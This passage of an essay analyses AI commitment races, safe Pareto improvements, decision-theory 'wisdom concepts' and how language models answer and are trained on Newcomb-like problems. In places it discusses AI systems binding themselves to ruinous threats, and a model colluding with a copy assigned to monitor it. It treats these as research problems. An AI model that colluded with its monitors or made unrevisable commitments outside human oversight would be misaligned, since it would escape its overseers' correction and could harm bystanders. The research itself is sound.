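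A defender of the usual lists could answer that the two cases differ in structure. AI catastrophe may be fairly likely, even if any one project changes its probability only slightly, just as a single vote barely changes the odds in an election. With acausal cooperation, the large stakes themselves may not exist. A tail discounter can therefore ignore the improbable stakes and still care about small changes in the probability of a likely catastrophe. This is the most principled way to use the charge of fanaticism against an acausal entry, but it works only if the chance that the stakes exist is below the cut-off. Tarsney's illustrative cut-off is 0.01%, and even the pessimistic figure of 0.03% is above that.

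The case for some entries doesn't depend on small probabilities or vast stakes. Losing control of AI, or letting a small group seize power with it, would harm billions of people who are already alive, so these entries would stay on the list, with somewhat less weight, even if we ignored the far future. Rules for owning space are more vulnerable to the charge of fanaticism, because most of their importance comes from enormous future populations and the chance that early rules will last. The same is true of efforts to shape the values of civilisations millions of years from now. According to a summary of Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill themselves consider objections to fanaticism among the strongest arguments against strong longtermism. Discounting small probabilities need not rule out every such entry, though. According to a summary of *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far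 Future*, Petra Kosonen argues that people can escape Pascal's mugging by ignoring small enough probabilities and still give priority to the far future.

An author who lists the ownership of space but drops acausal cooperation as fanatical therefore has to explain why the assumptions behind acausal cooperation are so much weaker. She may well be able to, since we can observe other galaxies but have never observed another civilisation. But that is an argument about evidence, and the charge of fanaticism adds little to it. Fanaticism is also a possible justification for the omission rather than a documented motive, since neither Bengio and colleagues nor Wei Dai gave it as a reason for leaving such subjects out.

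### Why the Wager favours committing early

The Wager can favor making a permanent commitment now over leaving the choice open, which is awkward for anyone who wants a list to discourage hasty commitments. In the earlier example, credence in EDT is 1%, and cooperating gains 1,000 if EDT is right and loses 1 if CDT is right. An engineer who permanently builds cooperation into an AI system can therefore expect 10 − 0.99 = 9.01. If she leaves the choice open and CDT is right, later decision-makers will refuse to cooperate and lose nothing. If EDT is right, they will cooperate with probability *r*, so she can expect 10*r* from waiting. Waiting is better only if *r* is above 90%, or above 99.99% if the gain is a million instead of a thousand.

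As the stakes rise, the engineer should become less tolerant of anyone who might later decide against cooperation. She would therefore have a reason to bind the system early, even though she is 99% sure that doing so is a mistake.

This changes if cooperation might do harm even when EDT is right, perhaps because most distant agents do the opposite of what we do. Suppose the chance of this is 10%, the harm would be as large as the gain, and later decision-makers would notice it in time. With a million units at stake, committing now is worth about 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 1,000,000 = 8,000, and waiting is worth 9,000*r*. The engineer should wait if *r* is above about 89%, and higher stakes no longer raise that threshold.

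## Commitment races: a concrete candidate for the lists

The Evidentialist's Wager can give an engineer a reason to bind an AI system early even if she has no rivals. Competition gives her another reason, which doesn't depend on evidential decision theory (EDT). When two parties want the same thing, the one that first gives up its freedom to back down often gets it, so each wants to commit first. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) warned that AI systems able to modify themselves could get caught in such a race, and that committing too soon could be disastrous for everyone.

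Kokotajlo warns about agents he calls consequentialists, who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options arose. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and give in to credible threats themselves. Reputation usually restrains them. For example, a pupil who considers only consequences may still refuse to hand over her lunch money, because giving in would invite more bullying. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, whoever commits first can largely control whoever commits later.

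### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, unless the other has just done the same. Suppose two AI systems face a similar choice, in which each can demand most of some resource or yield.

| | The other yields | The other demands |
|---|---|---|
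| Yield | 2 each | 1, and the other gets 3 |
| Demand | 3, and the other gets 1 | −10 each |

Before they meet, each system can secretly bind itself to demand. When they meet, each finds out whether the other did so. Assume that a system that has stayed free always yields, because it either faces a bound opponent or settles for the compromise with another free system. If the other system binds itself with probability *p*, binding is worth

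3(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 3 − 13*p*,

and staying free is worth

2(1 − *p*) + *p* = 2 − *p*.

Binding is better only if *p* is below 1/12, or about 8.3%.

In the symmetric equilibrium, where neither system can gain by changing its behaviour, each binds with probability 1/12, so both bind in 1 case in 144. Each system averages about 1.92, just under the 2 it would get if neither could bind. If each side loses 1,000 in a collision instead of 10, each binds with probability 1/1,002 and both bind in about one case in a million, so the average is still just under 2.

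The race therefore does little damage on average when the systems judge each other accurately, but it is dangerous when they misjudge. Suppose each system thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will bind. Each then expects 2.35 from binding and 1.95 from staying free, so both bind and both get −10. Learning more about each other first would have prevented this, but a system that waits may find its rival already bound and have to yield.

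In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might make such a foolish commitment, because each benefits individually from committing sooner, although all would benefit from learning more before anyone commits. They may therefore bind themselves before they are wise enough to choose well.

He imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give the demander, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

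These two ideas of fairness can lead to very different divisions. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of energy. The larger one can use all of it, and the smaller one can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of what it could use, so the larger system gets about 67 and the smaller one about 33. If the larger system has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the smaller one to the Nash solution, each will see the other's sincere claim as bullying.

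Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might make more of them. They could commit permanently by altering their code, and others might find such a commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than a human bully. Reputation might also restrain AI systems less, for instance if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit weakness.

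Becoming updateless is an extreme way to commit early, because it fixes an agent's response to every threat, offer and rival at once. An agent that did this while knowing little about bargaining would be like someone signing a thousand contracts without reading them. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, and later wrote that he was glad he couldn't actually bind himself.

### When the parties can only model each other

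In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver doesn't see it, so one commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that the other driver can still see the wearer, and that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment, because the wearer has decided to act on what she already believes.

Agents who can't exchange signals have to predict each other's commitments using models. Which agent commits first then depends little on when the commitments are made. If civilisation A yields because it predicts a commitment by B, and B made that commitment without considering A, then B committed first in the relevant sense, even if B evolved a billion years later. Nobody can bluff an accurate modeller, since it would work out the real policy. Kokotajlo therefore expects constant pressure to commit quickly, before thinking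 further.

A collision would also look different. B can't attack A, but it could harm something A cares about within B's own reach, for instance by simulating A's people and mistreating them. The −10 is a real loss to A only if A cares what happens there. The two sides also couldn't call off the conflict once they had both committed.

The race may be weaker among agents who reason alike. Suppose a system thinks the other system has a 10% chance of binding if it binds itself, but will certainly stay free if it stays free. If it uses EDT, it values binding at 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 and staying free at 2, so it stays free. A system that uses causal decision theory (CDT) and thinks the other has a 5% chance of binding whatever it does will bind. One commenter recalled a similar point from 2009, that an agent can't always gain by thinking less if its opponents are likely to decide to think less too. But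 this protects only agents whose decisions about when to bind are correlated, and nobody has measured that correlation, either here or for evidential cooperation.

### When knowing more is a disadvantage

Suppose one player in Chicken plans to look first and demand only if the other yields. If the other player learns of this plan, they will demand, confident of winning. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) explains that a player who lets her move depend on the other player's gives that player power over it. In the earlier game, a system sure to yield to a bound opponent can end up with 1, while a system sure never to yield can end up with 3.

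Thinking can harm a player as much as looking can, because a rough guess about the other player, or even some basic game theory, might reveal a reason to yield. A player who fears this will want to commit before she thinks further. Soto argues that she can't solve the problem by learning everything and then ignoring whatever weakens her position. If she decides what to ignore based on what she has learned, the other player can exploit that decision, and if she decides in advance, she has already committed herself.

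Chi Nguyen worried that AI systems that learn too much might no longer be able to make an agreement that would have benefited both sides. In a commitment race, an opponent can exploit the extra knowledge.

Some authors therefore advise against modelling other agents in detail too early. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could keep working on the theory of bargaining but avoid thinking about what hostile agents are likely to commit to until it has adopted a good strategy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), advises a civilisation to commit to resisting threats before simulating a hostile AI. Kokotajlo also says thinking about acausal trade is in some sense already engaging in it.

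Someone listing irreversible choices who believed this might leave the subject out without explaining why, since an explanation would draw attention to it. So the lack of any such explanation from Bengio and colleagues or from Dai is only weak evidence that the danger played no part in their choices.

The danger is less convincing as a justification. The advice is mainly about detailed models of particular agents, which only very powerful AI systems could build. Warning developers against hasty commitments doesn't require anyone to model a distant extortionist, and Kokotajlo wants people to think much more about how to prevent disastrous commitments. Developers who have never heard of the danger also have no reason to make an AI system settle its bargaining policy before it studies hostile agents. An author could reasonably include the warning but leave out detailed accounts of what particular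 agents might threaten.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which no longer prioritises research on evidential cooperation, now has a research programme on commitments between AI systems. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the centre in April 2026, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before discovering that their claims total 120%.

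Each could instead commit to demand 60% unless the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni points out that a system might expect others to exploit this exception by making high demands, and so prefer an unconditional commitment.

He wants to develop safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) as a remedy. An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off regardless of their original strategies. More formally, let *p* be the list of programs the agents would use to bargain. A transformation *f* is an SPI if, for every *p* in some set, no agent does worse when they use *f*(*p*) than when they use *p*.

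In one of his examples, A and B negotiate over which values to give a successor. A demands a 50% share for its values whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B sets off the device. Under an SPI, both keep their demands but add a clause: if the other side has the same clause and the talks fail, each will propose that both try to take over without doomsday devices. They still fight, but far less destructively, and they don't have to agree on what is fair.

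A surrogate goal is another example. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. An agent could give its successor an otherwise pointless aversion to, say, anyone painting a certain asteroid blue. The successor would be slightly more willing to give in to threats against the asteroid than to equally credible threats against anything else it cares about. Extortionists would then prefer to threaten the asteroid, and carrying out the threat would only turn the asteroid blue.

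Making conflict less harmful can backfire, however. In the game of Chicken, suppose the two systems agree to replace the collision with a simulated fight in which each loses 2 instead of 10. If each still binds with probability 1/12, its average payoff rises from about 1.92 to 1.97. But if they adjust to the smaller loss, each binds with probability 1/4 and averages only 1.75, which is less than it averaged without the agreement.

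DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects agents to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but exactly what they should require isn't settled. One possible rule requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins. A stricter rule also requires that demand to be the one it would have chosen if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% in either case, but would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI, satisfies the first rule but breaks the second.

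The early commitments DiGiovanni fears can look sensible. Developers worried about misalignment might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans. AI systems or their developers might also make crude commitments that rule out SPIs later, or fix their demands before they adopt a surrogate goal. An agent that sets its demands first may set them too high, because it won't suffer from threats against the surrogate goal.

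Agents might also insist on different SPIs, which would return them to the bargaining problem they wanted to escape. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would individually prefer to use the same SPI. Their results assume that agents commit independently of each other, that they can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments, and that no agent expects to be treated worse for offering an SPI. DiGiovanni wants to find out which of these assumptions the results need.

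He expects AI systems to use SPIs by default, though he doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. The case for the research depends on the remaining chance of failure and the enormous damage a war would do. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that only about 2.5 full-time staff work on the subject. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), participants in a February workshop stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that catch unambiguously bad behaviour in AI models. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) outlines how he would run such tests, which could show, for example, whether a model recommends an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives.

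### Would a superintelligence find this easy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo's post that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparently committed opponent get into commitment races. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. If someone demands $6 and Yudkowsky considers $5 fair, he accepts with slightly less than 5/6 probability. The other player then gets, on average, slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so she gains nothing over a fair split, and committing earlier doesn't help. The policy also limits the losses from sincere disagreements about fairness, since a player who believes she deserves $6 still gets a deal about five times in six.

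Critics in the same discussion noted that another agent might do the reverse and punish anyone who insists on $5, to make them accept its own idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's policy deters opponents who respond to incentives, but an opponent may already have bound itself in the hope that he would be the one to respond. Dai said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he didn't know how to derive the solution from first principles either.

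Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well. He is less confident about the systems people will build, which might learn bargaining from humans or use a simple textbook theory. Even so, he thinks powerful AI systems would most likely squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually form a stable government. The problem is still one of his top priorities because he finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

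The April 2025 post argues that there is no real hurry. An agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it does so before reading anyone else's and stays simple enough for others to simulate. Each agent then claims a share of a pie without looking at the other's claim. If the claims add up to more than the whole pie, each agent destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own claim leaves over. It also destroys half a percentage point more of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%.

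By the same rule, if both claim 50 + *k* percent, each gets 50 − 3*k* percent. Two agents who claim 60 percent each, as in DiGiovanni's example, would keep 20 percent each and destroy the other 60 percent of the pie. Small misjudgments therefore destroy little of the pie, but the scheme relies on superintelligent agents never making large ones.

On 13 April the post's author lowered the estimated chance that the solution works to 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine another in enough detail to receive its threat. Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose an opponent bound itself before it could know whether anyone would yield. Yielding to this opponent can't have encouraged it to do so, so a careful agent might make an exception and yield. But then an agent can win by binding itself in ignorance, as long as it doesn't know that this is a winning strategy,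 and the race may begin again.

Another reader argued that refusing such an opponent punishes the decision to become bound. If unfair agents often disguised themselves as simple, immovable ones, everyone would learn to distrust immovable opponents. The author thought this might be a better explanation of why races end fairly, but was less certain than before that they do. The author still hoped that the pie scheme could keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster. The exchange shows how an argument for an easy solution can seem complete until someone considers one more exception, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would fail.

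### Does updatelessness help?

Soto disagrees with the common answer that superintelligent systems will simply be updateless. In the game above, an updateless system that starts with a 5% estimate will bind, and it won't back down when it learns that the other has also bound. An ordinary system would then yield and get 1 instead of −10, but opponents who know that it yields have more reason to bind against it. Soto sees this as a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning and the strategic benefits of not reacting to what one learns.

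Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness doesn't require anyone to avoid information. An updateless agent learns freely and responds as its past self would have wanted, which prevents knowledge from harming it. Soto accepted this description but said his argument still holds, because the agent has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which information. Agents with different initial beliefs will decide differently, so their policies can conflict even if each is best by its own agent's beliefs.

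Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will settle the matter. A more powerful system gets better at most tasks because the tasks don't get harder as it improves, but a copy of itself is just as difficult to beat at the board game Go because the copy improves too. Smarter bargainers may find better ways to cooperate, but also to trick each other. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

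One reader proposed a compromise: agents would respond to everything they calculate but remain updateless about what they observe, which would remove the incentive to avoid thinking. Soto replied that some agents might still try to gain an advantage by being updateless about calculations too. Open-minded updatelessness, a more flexible version, leaves room for new insights, but he doesn't think it removes the trade-off. Updatelessness may well help agents whose starting beliefs are compatible, but an engineer can't count on it to prevent races between systems that different developers have trained differently.

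### An entry that doesn't need acausal trade

Commitment races could go on a list of irreversible AI-era choices without any claim about distant civilisations. The entry would require several AI systems, or the states and companies behind them, to have conflicting aims, enough power to harm each other, and the ability to bind themselves or their successors before others could verify what they had done. None of this depends on a very large universe or on the truth of EDT, and CDT agents also race to commit in Chicken. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* likewise presents SPIs in ordinary game-theoretic terms, as commitments that keep a game strategically equivalent but improve its payoffs.

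The strongest reason to leave commitment races off the lists is that an AI system may have no rivals strong enough to threaten it. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that raw power matters more than negotiating skill, because an extortionist can gain only as much as it can threaten to destroy. If a single AI system became far stronger than all others, it would have little to fear from anyone on Earth. Kokotajlo accepted that bargaining on Earth might then matter less, but noted that the acausal version of the problem would remain. The ordinary version therefore depends on several powers developing advanced AI at roughly the same time, a situation policymakers already worry about.

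A list can describe commitment races in familiar language, for instance as AI systems locking in incompatible demands before anyone can check them. Researchers can test whether current models do this, so a report for governments would not have to omit the entry for lack of evidence, as it would an acausal one. A developer who followed the warning would also be less likely to bind a system permanently in its dealings with civilisations it can never contact.

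## Anthony DiGiovanni's list: whether the questions can wait for wiser AI

A developer who wants to avoid hasty commitments could instruct AI systems to become wiser before they do anything irreversible in an unfamiliar domain. Anthony DiGiovanni discussed this policy in *Clarifying "wisdom"* (2025), an EA Forum post. He finds it appealing but asks what kind of wisdom the systems would need. He answers with a list of philosophical topics that people may have to think about, at least at a high level, before they hand such decisions to AI.

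DiGiovanni's list includes decision theory, and his main example is acausal trade. Even if developers succeed in making AI do what they intend, he writes, some remaining challenges, such as deciding whether and how to trade acausally, "could be prone to irreversible, catastrophic mistakes". Acausal trade is the kind of high-stakes interaction after superintelligence that he knows best, and he doesn't think it is special in being prone to such mistakes.

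He illustrates the problem with a dialogue between two copies of an AI that excels at every task with objective feedback. One copy estimates a 0.213 chance that certain distant superintelligences make decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first replies that they work, because they have produced accurate forecasts in many other settings. But principles of this kind define what "working" means, and the first copy can't explain why success elsewhere should count here. The copies then decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and idealise those views, but they get stuck on what "idealise" means.

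### What counts as a wisdom concept

DiGiovanni calls something a wisdom concept if views about it affect what makes a decision a catastrophic mistake, and if nobody can clearly verify that one view is more correct than another.

Decision theory meets both conditions. Suppose an AI system permanently gives a thousandth of its resources to distant strangers. This may be very worthwhile under evidential decision theory (EDT), but it is pure waste under causal decision theory (CDT). Two people could agree on every physical fact about the universe and still disagree about whether the system had made a mistake, so they couldn't settle the question by waiting to see what happens.

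| Topic | A question it raises |
|---|---|
| Meta-philosophy | When is a change of philosophical view progress, and when is it drift or manipulation? |
| Epistemology | What makes a belief rational when the evidence doesn't settle the matter? |
| Ontology | What is fundamentally real, and what exactly is the "agent" that decides? |
| Unawareness | How should an agent choose when it has never thought of some of the possibilities? |
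| Bounded cognition | What standard applies to an agent that can't work out everything its information implies? |
| Anthropics | What can an agent infer from the fact that it exists and observes what it does? |
| Decision theory | Should an agent assess single acts or whole policies, and what does it take to commit? |
| Normative uncertainty | What should an agent do when it is unsure which of its standards are right? |

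Agreement on a general theory may leave the practical question open. DiGiovanni points out that two supporters of EDT might disagree about what it means to decide to practise evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). One might take it to mean committing to cooperate with everyone who makes the same commitment, and the other, performing a single cooperative act. The two decisions are evidence about different groups of agents, so they could have very different expected benefits.

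His example of normative uncertainty is an AI system that is unsure how to assign probabilities. ECL recommends very different actions under two rival views of rational belief. The system can't resolve this by assigning a probability to each view, because it would need one of the views to do so.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) may challenge the second condition. It notes that many decision theorists have strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem but never specify an objective measure of performance. It proposes a causal model of the problem and compares EDT, CDT and a third theory by the expected utility they achieve in that model. Anyone who accepts the model and the measure can check the result. But a two-boxer who thinks the problem rewards irrationality already rejects payoffs as the test, so the disagreement would shift to which measure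 to use.

When DiGiovanni's list appeared on LessWrong, one reader called it a distillation of what people on the forum already think about. DiGiovanni largely agreed, and said that only unawareness and alternatives to standard views of probability were seriously neglected. Unlike someone writing for ministers, he had little reason to worry that his readers would find decision theory too strange for a list.

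### The argument against leaving it all to AI

DiGiovanni grants that some of these irreversible decisions need not be urgent. A civilisation could put off acausal trade for a very long time. But he worries about who will be thinking in the meantime, and what assumptions they will make.

The first AI systems that people trust with these questions will have some attitude towards them, even if nobody chose it. That attitude will influence how the systems investigate, what they accept as an answer and eventually how their successors decide. If developers have achieved intent alignment, meaning that an AI tries to do what they want, the right attitudes might come with it by definition. But nobody can observe intent alignment directly. People can see that a system hasn't disempowered anyone and does well on tasks they can check. Nobody knows whether such a system would also share the attitudes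 people would endorse on reflection. If it doesn't, handing everything over to it could be "garbage in, garbage out", because its answers would depend on the attitudes it started with.

Leaving the questions to a large population of copied human minds might be safer, but DiGiovanni sees similar problems. Nobody could verify which humans were wisest on these questions, so chance might determine whom the others defer to. Competition might also spread philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

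DiGiovanni leaves open how much work people should do in advance, and on which topics. This matters for a list of irreversible choices because the argument supports some early thinking about these subjects but doesn't show that they deserve more of it than, say, preventing a coup.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An AI system could protect itself against early mistakes by staying willing to revise commitments it made with too little understanding. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin work out what this would involve for an agent that follows the policy that looked best at the outset. They focus on agents that fail to think of a relevant possibility at all, rather than agents that think of it but consider it unlikely.

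Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first but perfectly foresees her policy. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she doesn't, −1 if she swerves after the predictor has dared, and −10 in a crash. An ordinary predictor swerves if Alice is sure to dare, and dares if she would give way. A "crazy" predictor dares regardless. If the chance of a crazy predictor is *p*, Alice can expect

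−10*p* from always daring, and −1 from giving way when the predictor dares,

so always daring is better only if *p* is below one tenth.

Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and commits to always daring. She then sees the predictor dare, which her picture of the game had ruled out, and realises that crazy predictors might exist. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this and dares too. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have given them at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If that probability is one half, always daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. She is correcting her initial probabilities rather than learning from evidence in the ordinary way, and she still judges the policy by the corrected ones.

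An ordinary predictor can take advantage of Alice if it foresees that she will give way once she thinks of crazy predictors. It can make her think of them by daring. Open-mindedness therefore lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against an ordinary predictor and raises it by 9 against a crazy one. Macé and colleagues show that in general no policy can guarantee both that an agent does what was best from its corrected starting point and that nobody can exploit its growing awareness. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable.

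An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded, either to save computation or to avoid acquiring beliefs that it currently rejects. Other agents might also find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make its threats more credible. This last incentive drives commitment races, so a developer can't assume that a system built to be open-minded will stay that way.

Closing off options early can also leave someone open to exploitation. DiGiovanni imagines someone who fears conflict and commits to accepting any offer above 20% in the ultimatum game, before she has heard of Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers. An opponent dividing $10 can then keep almost $8. Under Yudkowsky's policy, she would accept that split about five times in eight, so the opponent would average slightly less than the $5 from an even split and have no reason to propose it.

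DiGiovanni wants an agent to be able to revise more than its list of possibilities. In his example, an AI system commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of its earlier self would have wanted. It defines "maximally wise" precisely, in terms of its current hypotheses, rules for setting prior probabilities and view of what exists. Later it stops fully endorsing Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief consists of probabilities updated from a prior, and no longer thinks in terms of priors. Its commitment still refers to them, so the system has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism with a clause meant to keep it flexible.

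To prevent this, the system or its developers had to notice that the definition contained a philosophical assumption, which is a smaller task than solving epistemology. DiGiovanni asks what minimal specification would be good enough to lock in, and how anyone could tell.

### What language models answer

His argument assumes that AI systems will acquire attitudes to these questions whether or not anyone plans it. Researchers can partly test this for decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is informative about what similar agents do. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, for instance about what a given theory recommends in some situation. A second expert checked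 the answers, and guessing gets 40% right. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, models that understood decision theory better were more likely to one-box, as were models with higher scores on general tests. In an informal check in June 2025, every model tested one-boxed, and another check in early 2026 had a similar result.

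Weaker models seem to favour EDT less, and their mistakes in applying it don't fully explain why. Oesterheld and colleagues grouped questions about the same scenario and found that a model's overall competence still predicted its attitude towards EDT after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was answering 98% of the capability questions correctly by August 2026. The correlation between competence and rejection of CDT also varies by company. It is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. Nobody has established why, but some researchers suspect that Anthropic trains on more text from, or influenced by, LessWrong, where one-boxing is popular.

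In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 73% of decision theorists chose two boxes, whereas we would expect most to choose one if capable reasoners naturally favoured EDT. Either the models favour EDT for a good reason that most specialists missed, or their training has made them favour it for reasons that have little to do with its merits. We can't tell which from the correlation, and DiGiovanni's second condition suggests that no benchmark will settle it.

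Even the leaning is hard to identify. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), a review of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Opus 4.7, notes that the model says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked. The review suggests that the scores reflect some other pattern, such as functional decision theory (FDT). Members of the team behind the dataset replied in the comments that FDT and EDT agree on almost all of its questions. They also looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with EDT. FDT gives the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, so the model's disagreements with EDT on those 13 don't indicate a preference for FDT.

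Other questions measure several things at once. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that the program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer but may only reflect a view about what assistants owe their users. Wording can also change the answer. In another informal test, Fable 5 took two boxes by default but one box when prompted to ignore what most philosophers think.

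### What they do, and what training does to them

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) examined choices instead of opinions. Nine language models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%.

The paper also proposes a simple theory of how similarity could matter. Let *b* be the chance that the other player changes strategy whenever you do. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. If both are cooperating, your expected payoff from defecting is 2(1 − *b*) + 0 × *b*, which is no better than the 1 you get from cooperating if *b* is at least one half. The theory reduces to ordinary game theory when *b* = 0 and treats the players as exact copies, who should cooperate, when *b* = 1.

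Six of the nine models followed roughly the same pattern, always defecting at 0% similarity, always cooperating at 100%, and reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, even against a perfectly similar player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never cooperated at higher similarity. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout. Each rate comes from only ten samples, so Haiku's 70% is seven games, but the difference between always and never cooperating is too large to be chance.

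The models that cooperated seemed to do so out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning and found that arguments from shared reasoning became more common as similarity rose, while concern for the players' combined welfare stayed rare. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded even to similarity scores based on random noise, and some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities.

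A questionnaire can therefore show whether a model understands the theories and which answers it tends to give. It is weak evidence of how the model would act as an agent, especially when the wording changes. The prisoner's dilemma results are better evidence of behaviour, but the games had no real stakes, and no model had to decide whether to bind itself or a successor.

Training can also change a model's stated philosophy as a side effect. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with the payoffs used above. They ran each prompt 16 times, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

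If 12 of the 16 answers cooperate, each cooperator meets 11 other cooperators and 4 defectors and averages 7/15, or about 0.47. Each defector meets 12 cooperators and 3 other defectors and averages 24/15, or 1.6. Defectors score above the group's average of 0.75, so training strengthens defection until all 16 answers defect and get 0.

Entirely objective scoring changed Kimi's view of which decision theory is correct, a question that has no objective answer. After 70 steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked in the abstract. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the EDT side to the CDT side and 2 moved the other way. Kimi never agreed at first that cooperating with a twin was irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 trials.

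The researchers designed the setup to make this effect easy to find, and they consider it very unlikely that companies train on anything so direct. They don't know how large the effect would be in commercial training, or whether later training would easily remove it. The experiment supports DiGiovanni's claim that training on checkable tasks can instil unintended attitudes, but not the stronger claim that those attitudes last.

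### What developers publish

At least one developer measures these attitudes before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on the models' tests, includes a section on decision theory in the alignment assessment, alongside tests for honesty and reckless behaviour. A company that publishes such results can notice when a new model's attitudes differ from the last one's.

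Anthropic says that it trains its models after pretraining to behave in line with the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it separately tests how well they adhere to it. A developer who accepted DiGiovanni's argument would want such a document to include a position on irrevocable commitments, because measuring a model's attitude toward them doesn't decide what that attitude should be or give the model guidance to follow. The position could be a modest one that doesn't require choosing between EDT and CDT, such as "Don't bind yourself or a successor to a bargaining policy that nobody can revise."

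Safety researchers at leading AI companies do discuss decision theory, according to someone who talks to them, but the subject came up because copies of a model might collude. A model that cooperates with its copies in a prisoner's dilemma might also cooperate with a copy that a company has assigned to monitor it. Developers could therefore have a good safety reason to train this tendency away. If the change generalised as it did with Kimi, the training would also shape the model's attitude to acausal trade.

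One model's attitudes could already reach the next through training data. Anthropic says it trained Mythos 5 and Fable 5 partly on synthetic data generated by other models. Nobody has shown that views about decision theory spread this way, but researchers could test this by training a small model on the output of one that strongly favours CDT.

### Replies to DiGiovanni

The most natural reply is that an aligned AI will reason about these topics better than we do, so early human work would be wasted. Recent progress makes this plausible. Cooper and colleagues built an index from tests of decision theory, consistency and the ability to judge arguments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 in August 2026, and they estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, although models still tend to do worse on questions whose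 answers nobody can verify.

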